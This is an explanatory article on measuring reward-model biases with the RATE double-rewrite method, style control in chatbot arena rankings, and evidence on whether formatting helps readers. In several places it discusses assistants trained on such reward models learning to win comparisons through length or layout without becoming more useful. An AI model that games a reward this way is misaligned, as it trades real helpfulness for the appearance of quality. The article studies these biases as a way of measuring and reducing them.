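Reber and colleagues illustrate the method with film reviews. The feature they test is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows the reward model's scores for two reviews.

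| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. With a single rewrite, the effect is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and zero for the second, an average of −1.0. This apparent effect comes entirely from the typos, which GPT-4o corrected while changing the first word. RATE compares −5.6 with −5.6 for the first review and −5.2 with −5.1 for the second. The average effect is then −0.05, so the false penalty almost disappears.

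The second review also shows that RATE can work even when rewriting changes some of the content. The review began "My girlfriend", which GPT-4o changed to "An ex-girlfriend" when told to start with a vowel. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contained the new and possibly false detail that she was an ex, so it could hardly affect the difference between their scores.

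### Why the unwanted changes cancel

The proof behind RATE divides an answer into three parts: the feature $w$, the properties $z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the properties $u$ that it may change (such as spelling). It then makes two assumptions.

One assumption is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. It doesn't have to make the same changes every time, as long as the probabilities are the same in both directions.

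The other is that the unwanted changes add to the score without interacting with the feature. We can then write the score as $f(w,z) + g(u)$, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Let $u'$ be the state of the changeable properties after the first rewrite and $u''$ their state after the second. For an answer that starts without the feature, a single rewrite gives

$$f(1,z) - f(0,z) + \big[g(u') - g(u)\big].$$

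The part in brackets is the reward for incidental changes such as corrected typos. RATE gives

$$f(1,z) - f(0,z) + \big[g(u') - g(u'')\big].$$

Because $u'$ and $u''$ have the same distribution, the bracketed term averages to zero and only the effect of the feature remains. With more answers, the estimate gets closer to the true effect. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

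The first assumption also requires the second rewrite to leave the text in the same general state as the first. This usually holds for typos, because the first rewrite has already corrected them. It may not hold for certainty, which repeated paraphrasing can keep raising, as it did in some of Belem and colleagues' radiology sentences. If a reward model favours confident wording, it would then score the second rewrite higher than the first for a reason unrelated to the feature. RATE partly protects against this because the version with the feature is the first rewrite for some answers and the second for others. The errors in these two groups would have opposite signs, and would cancel in the overall average if the groups were the same size and drifted equally.

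### Experiments with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the true effect or could make a good guess. In the full vowel experiment, they scored IMDB film reviews with FsfairX and gradually increased the share of misspelled words in reviews that started with a vowel. As typos increased, the estimated penalty for starting with a vowel grew when it was calculated from the originals or from single rewrites, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

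The next experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which also gives each text a numerical score but should depend very little on length. The team varied the selection of about 9,000 reviews to make positive ones increasingly likely to be long, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As this correlation grew, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of length that wasn't real. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not. The second rewrite therefore helped less here than in the vowel experiment, where typos had been added for the rewrites to correct.

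In a third test, the team measured how ArmoRM responds to helpfulness, sampling the answers so that helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, but it should not depend on the sampling. The simple estimate rose with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's varying less.

These experiments are good evidence that RATE can remove the influence of properties that a rewriter treats the same way whether it is adding or removing a feature. They don't test a feature like headings, where adding and removing are different tasks.

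### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues next applied RATE to FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, a retrained version of FsfairX. The simple comparison found much larger effects of length than RATE did, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. By RATE's estimates, OffsetBias was less of an improvement on length than it had seemed, and the retraining appeared to have made the model penalise complexity.

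The appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for the original and both rewrites. In these examples, the second rewrite shrinks the apparent effect of length. With single rewrites, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. With RATE, which compares the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in five cases and lower in three, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but one of them shows why it shrinks. The original was a careless note about "ssd's", with its points run together after dashes. GPT-4o was told only to make it longer, but it also corrected the capitals and put the points in a list. Its shortened version of that text kept both improvements, so the apparent reward for length fell by about three quarters.

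Later work still found length bias in reward models, which counts against the stronger conclusion that the bias is an illusion. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persisted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), used RATE's double rewrites and found that reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people who saw the same kind of pairs. Reward models' preference for length can therefore be weaker than simple comparisons suggest but still stronger than people's. The two papers used different prompts and mostly different reward models, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

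### Adding headings and removing them

Reber and colleagues tested length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, but not formatting. The argument below is therefore an analysis of how their assumptions apply to formatting, not an experimental result.

A rewriter that adds headings has to write them, divide the text into sections and often shorten sentences into bullets. It may also drop hedges and connecting words such as "though". A rewriter that removes headings has to join the fragments into paragraphs, which may mean adding connecting words or repeating a subject. There is little reason to expect these changes to be equally common in both directions, as typo fixes might be.

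Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points for headings and another 0.2 when an answer drops a hedge. The rewriter always drops the hedge when it adds headings, leaves it alone when it removes them, and never puts back a hedge that is gone. RATE then gives these estimates:

| Original answer | Version with headings | Version without headings | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with a hedge | No hedge | No hedge | 0.3 |
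| With headings and a hedge | No hedge | Hedge kept | 0.5 |

When the original is plain, the first rewrite drops the hedge and the second doesn't restore it. Both rewrites lack the hedge, so its loss doesn't affect the estimate, which is correct. When the original has headings, the first rewrite keeps the hedge and the second drops it, so the estimate includes the reward for sounding confident. With equal numbers of each kind of original, the overall estimate is 0.4, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

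If the rewriter restored the hedge whenever it removed the headings, both estimates would be 0.5. Because the errors would be identical, a developer who compared the two groups would find nothing wrong.

The second assumption is doubtful too. Headings probably help a long answer more than a short one, so their effect on the score may depend on length. If the rewriter lengthens every answer, RATE would measure the value of headings in answers longer than the developer's own.

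This depends partly on what "formatting" means, since the words of a heading are arguably part of the heading. A developer who always uses the same rewriter may want to know the combined effect of all its changes, but that effect would not show how a reward model responds to layout alone. It could also depend on which features the rewriter adds, since a model such as ArmoRM gives higher scores for bold type but not for lists.

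Bharadwaj and colleagues applied double rewrites to formatting. GPT-4o made answers to 100 questions "more structured" and was then meant to remove the added structure. Reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and their choices were closer to people's on this feature than on any other. Fine-tuning the reward models to favor structure less increased their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs, though the difference could be due to chance. A large treatment effect therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the reward model, since people may favor the same feature.

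Their procedure always added structure first. This order gives the right answer in the invented example, but it doesn't correct for anything GPT-4o loses while removing structure. The plain version has also always been rewritten one more time than the structured version, so gradual drift can't cancel out. In addition, the published prompt for removing structure is word for word the same as the one for removing flattery, with instructions to remove language that agrees with the user. This may be only a printing error, but if GPT-4o really received that prompt, the "plain" answers could have kept their lists, and the 89.5% would not measure a preference for structure.

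### Checking the rewriter in each direction

Before trusting an estimate, a developer can check the first assumption by having the rewriter add headings to a few hundred plain answers and remove them from a few hundred formatted ones. The developer then counts the hedges, exceptions and words gained or lost in each direction. The two sets of answers should cover the same questions and have similar content before rewriting. If hedges disappear from 20% of the answers that gain headings but only 5% of those that lose them, RATE's estimate will include some of the reward for confident wording. Planting hedges in the original answers makes the count easier, as planting errors does in tests of automated judges.

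As another check, after both rewrites, a program strips the headings, bold type and list marks from the two versions, and the reward model scores the bare text. If the scores still differ, the difference must come from the wording or from stray line breaks. For bold type, the program could replace the second rewrite, since deleting the asterisks changes no words. Headings are harder to delete cleanly because their words may carry information.

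Reber and colleagues suggest running an experiment like the one with vowels to see whether errors cancel. For formatting, a developer could add typos only to answers with headings and see whether the estimate changes. An unchanged estimate would confirm that RATE removes the effect of typos, but the test could miss changes that the rewriter makes in only one direction. Adding hedges at different rates to answers with and without headings would be more informative.

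Liu and colleagues, who built BiasReducer, also treat imperfect rewriting as a problem. They used rewrites in both directions to find where a reward model represents formatting, and they reserved one number in their encoder for changes common to all rewrites. They then checked whether forward and reverse rewrites gave consistent results. Without the training term for those common changes, the gains on Arena-StyleConflict were smaller for three of the five reward models but larger for the other two, so it is unclear whether this correction helps.

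Results in *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the direction of a rewrite matters in practice. They trained models to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, then tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. In one set-up with FsfairX, adding the cause changed the score as predicted 65.33% of the time and removing it 58.55%, but both worked for only 48.44% of explanations. Adding worked more often than removing in 17 of the 18 set-ups with their own explanation models. This would be expected if rewriting improves answers in general, because that makes a predicted rise in score more likely and a predicted fall less likely. But the two tests also started from different answers, one losing and one winning, so the gap can't be attributed to the rewriter alone.

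Methods like RATE rely on a list of features chosen in advance, which He and colleagues criticise. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading reward model often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing, which supports the criticism because few people would have thought to test for it. A developer could combine the two methods by using RATE to estimate the effect of whatever biases the search finds.

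### Alternatives to a second rewrite

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that any edit meant to change one feature of a text also makes incidental changes in wording. A language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text.

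This criticism is weaker against RATE than against counts of changed answers. Random changes in either direction add to the count, but they cancel out when RATE averages the rises and falls in a score. The paraphrase would still be a useful control for formatting. If rewording an answer without changing its layout raised the reward as much as adding headings did, the developer would have little reason to attribute the increase to the headings. But the two increases could match by coincidence, because adding headings and paraphrasing may introduce different unwanted changes.

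Some methods for training reward models still rely on single rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in each pair to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. It uses only the size of the change, so if a rewrite also corrected a typo, the effect of the correction would count as sensitivity to formatting, and random effects of rewording would not cancel out. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also trains on model-written variants and acknowledges that they are imperfect. Imperfect rewrites are less of a problem for training a more accurate reward model, which the developer can test directly, than for measuring a bias.

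*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical correction called covariate residualization, which tries to separate the feature from other information in the text before estimating its effect. RATE is easier to apply because the researcher doesn't have to list the other properties that might matter. It is also fairly cheap, as Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

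Neither rewrite is useful if the feature makes no sense for the text. GPT-4o produced the phrase "frustratingly square" when asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone. A heading on a one-sentence answer would be similarly artificial, so a test of formatting should leave out answers that no sensible writer would divide into sections.

### From the reward model to the model it trains

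RATE measures how a reward model scores finished answers. Reber and colleagues note that it doesn't show how a model trained on those scores will behave. In reinforcement learning, an assistant learns from differences between the scores of its own answers, so a reward for headings has nothing to teach an assistant that already uses them in every answer. Even a small reward could matter if the assistant uses headings in half its answers, because it could earn that reward on almost every prompt.

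A reward bonus of 0.1 would have little influence if the assistant's answers to a prompt typically differed by several points in quality, but it could decide which answer scored highest if they were nearly equal. RATE's average doesn't show which prompts have answers close enough for the bonus to matter.

Liu and colleagues made an assistant's answers shorter by editing the reward model used to train it, so some of a reward model's preferences carry over to the assistant. To find out whether RATE predicts style drift, a developer could use it to estimate how much headings affect the scores of several reward models, train a copy of the same assistant with each, and count the headings in its answers before and after training. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

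## What votes and reading tests say about formatting

The people who rated the ReAlign and TexAes models leaned towards the polished style, though the two readers in Soumik's test had no clear preference for Markdown. People may prefer a formatted answer because the layout helps them find the main points, steps and exceptions, and in that case some style drift is worth having. But the layout may also make the answer look more careful and complete than it is, which would mean the trained model has learned to win comparisons without becoming more useful.

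Votes alone can't show whether formatting helps people read an answer or only makes it more appealing, because the formatted answer should win in both cases. A better test would give people the same words in different layouts and measure how they use the text.

| Measure | If layout helps readers | If layout only improves appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the content | More correct answers with formatting | No difference |
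| Time to find a step or exception | Shorter with formatting | No difference |
| Planted errors | Readers notice as many or more | Readers notice no more, and perhaps fewer |
| Trust in an answer that contains an error | No higher with formatting | Higher with formatting |

Both explanations could apply to the same answer. A numbered list might help someone find a step and also make them less likely to question it.

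### Adding style to a ranking model

Most of the evidence on human preferences comes from arenas, which are websites where a person asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arenas usually rank models with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. The practice of adding style to this ranking, known as style control, reached Chatbot Arena in August 2024 with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS, the research group behind the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude lower than many users expected. In its model, the probability that model A beats model B is

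$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in a feature $f$, such as the number of bold phrases. It is measured in standard deviations, so a value of 1 is a typical gap between two answers. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The arena estimates all the strengths and coefficients together from the votes, then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone.

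LMSYS used four features: length, headings, lists and bold type. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, so that answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33) and answers of 500 and 520 tokens as nearly the same (0.02). Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold type to 0.056. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so these higher coefficients included some of the association between length and votes.

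When the ranking model included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Both language models are now old, but arenas still use this ranking method.

### Bold type in French votes

The largest recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It fitted this kind of model to 137,113 votes on 116 language models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It left out ties and counted only the text visible when the person voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

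| Feature | Considered alone | With the other four features in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

A rise of 19% in the odds is smaller than it may sound. If two models are equally strong and their answers match in every other feature, each has even odds of winning, or 1 to 1. One standard deviation more bold type changes the odds to 1.19 to 1, and the probability of winning becomes

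$$\frac{1.19}{1 + 1.19} \approx 0.543.$$

The answer with more bold type would therefore win about 54 of 100 decisive votes instead of 50, a difference of about 30 points on the rating scale that arenas use.

The estimate also depends on which other variables the statistical model includes. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold type fell to 11.0%, or about 53 wins in 100, and lists no longer had a detectable association with winning.

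Developers shouldn't assume the French figure holds elsewhere, because results can vary widely with the voters and models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare chat models trained by AI agents, and measured style the same way LMSYS did. The coefficient for bold type was 0.223 in one round of voting and about zero in the next, although lists had a clear positive coefficient in both. Each round had only about a thousand votes or fewer, and the models were trained further between rounds.

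### Why these figures are associations

The two answers in each comparison in the French data came from different models, so they could differ in accuracy, completeness, tone or anything else that matters to voters. No one tested bold type by adding it to an otherwise unchanged answer.

The ranking model corrects for part of this problem. It gives every model its own strength $\beta$, so a model that is always good and always uses bold type doesn't inflate the coefficient for bold type. Without this adjustment, the figure in the full analysis would have been 29.1% instead of 11.0%.

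But the quality of a single model's answers also varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model usually gives helpful answers with several bold phrases but sometimes refuses in one plain sentence. It will lose most of the votes on its refusals, which also have no bold type. The regression would then attribute some wins to bold type when they came from answering the question. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals, correctness and the difficulty of the prompt among the differences that their statistical model can't remove.

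Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard with style control. Users there tended to prefer answers that were longer and more richly formatted, but also answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, or that some unmeasured difference between the answers may explain the pattern. Such a difference could also make the coefficient for formatting misleading.

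### Votes after one question and after several

Bold type was much less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the analysis of formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold type went with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after two or more. Between two otherwise equal models, the one with more bold type would win 57 times in 100 after one question and 52 times in 100 after two or more.

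Variety of vocabulary, which a person can notice only by reading, hardly followed this pattern. In the full analysis, more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.2% higher odds after one question and 13.7% higher odds after several, a difference that could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that layout mainly improves appearances, and the first impression fades once people have seen more of what each model can do. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type helps readers find the main ideas and matters most when they have little else to go on. The votes fit both explanations. People also choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who voted later may have had different questions or different reasons for asking them.

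Bold type was associated with higher odds of winning for explanations (26.7% higher), summaries (34.7%) and advice (38.9%), where a reader may want to find the main point quickly. For translations, where emphasis has no obvious use, the estimate was negative (−11.8%) but not distinguishable from zero. If voters simply liked the look of bold type, it should have helped translations too. This is only a hint that voters reward layout where it is useful, because a simple keyword program assigned the tasks and put about a third of the prompts in a leftover category.

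### What style control does to a leaderboard

In the French data, ratings with and without control for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, so the overall order of strong and weak models barely changed. But many models have similar ratings, so a small change can move a model past many others. Mistral Large, which formats heavily, fell from 3rd place to 24th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Controlling for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

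Zilinskas and colleagues compared the vote-based ranking with seven tests that don't involve votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that combines many benchmarks. Agreement should have risen if the preference for formatting were pure bias, but each of these changes was small enough to be due to chance.

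This result is weak evidence against the idea that style control simply reveals a model's ability, but it doesn't show that formatting helps readers. The tests mostly cover subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, and don't measure whether a person can follow the answer. Some of the models that moved furthest on Compar:IA's public leaderboard were also missing from the Epoch comparison.

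Despite this uncertainty, public leaderboards now often adjust for style. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has done so by default since May 2025, and Compar:IA also does so by default. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. However, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to using the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects on search answers.

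Adjusting ratings for length and formatting can almost erase one model's lead over another. In the first round of RSI Arena, people's votes gave NVIDIA's own chat model a rating of 1,182 and the best model trained by an AI agent 1,161. After adjustment, the ratings were 1,095 and 1,094. The raw ratings describe which answers people preferred, while the adjusted ratings estimate which they would have preferred if the answers had the same length and formatting.

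A developer who has trained a model on polished answers should look at both raw and style-adjusted votes. If the model leads its control arm in raw votes but not in adjusted ones, the measured style features can explain the lead. The polishing may still have helped readers, because the adjustment also removes any real benefit they got from the layout. Adjusting for length likewise removes a real benefit when an answer is longer because it is more complete.

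### What happens when people read formatted text

The best evidence that formatting helps readers comes from research on teaching materials. Headings, emphasis and visual pointers, which educational psychologists call signals, show readers what is important or how a text is organised. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which Zilinskas and colleagues discuss, combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, signals helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. People also found the work less demanding and looked more at the relevant parts.

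These studies strongly support the claim that layout can help, because they measured learning as well as preference. The finding applies to polished answers only if the rewriter marks the right things. A textbook author knows what students should learn and can put the key term in bold. The TexAes model bolded every occurrence of "bug", so readers couldn't tell from the bolding which occurrence mattered.

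The evidence for breaking up a text is less favourable. Van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and colleagues (2014), in *Connectives and layout as processing signals*, tracked the eyes of secondary-school students as they read schoolbook texts that either ran on continuously or started each sentence on a new line. Students read more slowly when the sentences were on separate lines. Connectives such as "therefore" sped up their reading, especially in continuous text.

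Slower reading doesn't necessarily mean worse understanding, and reports of the research differ on whether layout affects understanding. *Omdat leerlingen moeite hebben met die teksten. Daarom!*, a Dutch summary by van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and Sanders, says that a fragmented layout made no difference to students. But Evers-Vermeul's *Short sentences, easy to read?* cites van Silfhout's work as evidence that an integrated layout helps secondary-school students understand a text. The type of question may explain the disagreement, since *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts* (van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and Sanders, 2014) found that the effects of text features varied with the aspect of comprehension.

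These experiments are most relevant to a rewriter that turns paragraphs into bullets, because such a rewriter puts each sentence on its own line and often deletes connectives such as "because" and "therefore". If nothing replaces them, readers have to work out the connections themselves. None of the experiments tested headings or bold type. A developer could keep the connectives and still add a few headings, which would preserve what helped these students and add the kind of signal that the meta-analysis supports.

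### Tests on AI answers

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI answer with and without formatting and then measured their comprehension, reading time or ability to find errors. Such a study would be easy to miss, since it could appear in a journal of education, design or computing. But *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which studies how the length of AI answers affects people's ability to detect errors, notes that comparatively little research has examined the structure of answers, such as paragraphs or bullets.

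In an older study, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The flaws didn't include poor layout, but the result shows that an answer's surface can outweigh its accuracy. That gives some reason to worry about rewriting for readability, which is meant to improve the surface.

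An arena could run part of the missing experiment by randomly removing the formatting from some answers before people vote. In 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment two years later. The experiment would show whether formatting changes votes, but researchers would also have to ask people about what they had read to find out whether formatting changes understanding.

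Pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) ran into several problems that such a test would also face. When people could look back at a long text, they tended to search it for each answer instead of trying to understand it. Many gave written responses too short to be useful, and some may have relied on what they already knew.

Formatting is partly meant to help people search an answer, because someone following instructions often returns to it to find the next step. A test could therefore have two parts. In one, people would read a short answer on an unfamiliar subject, then take a multiple-choice quiz on its conditions and exceptions without access to the answer. In the other, they would keep a longer answer on the screen while researchers timed how long they took to find a particular step. Half of the answers in each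 part could contain a planted error, to see whether formatting makes people more or less likely to notice it.

The test would need far more people than the small rating studies of polished answers have used. Suppose readers of plain text answer 70% of the questions correctly and formatting raises this to 75%. If each person answers one question, researchers would need about 1,250 people per layout to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
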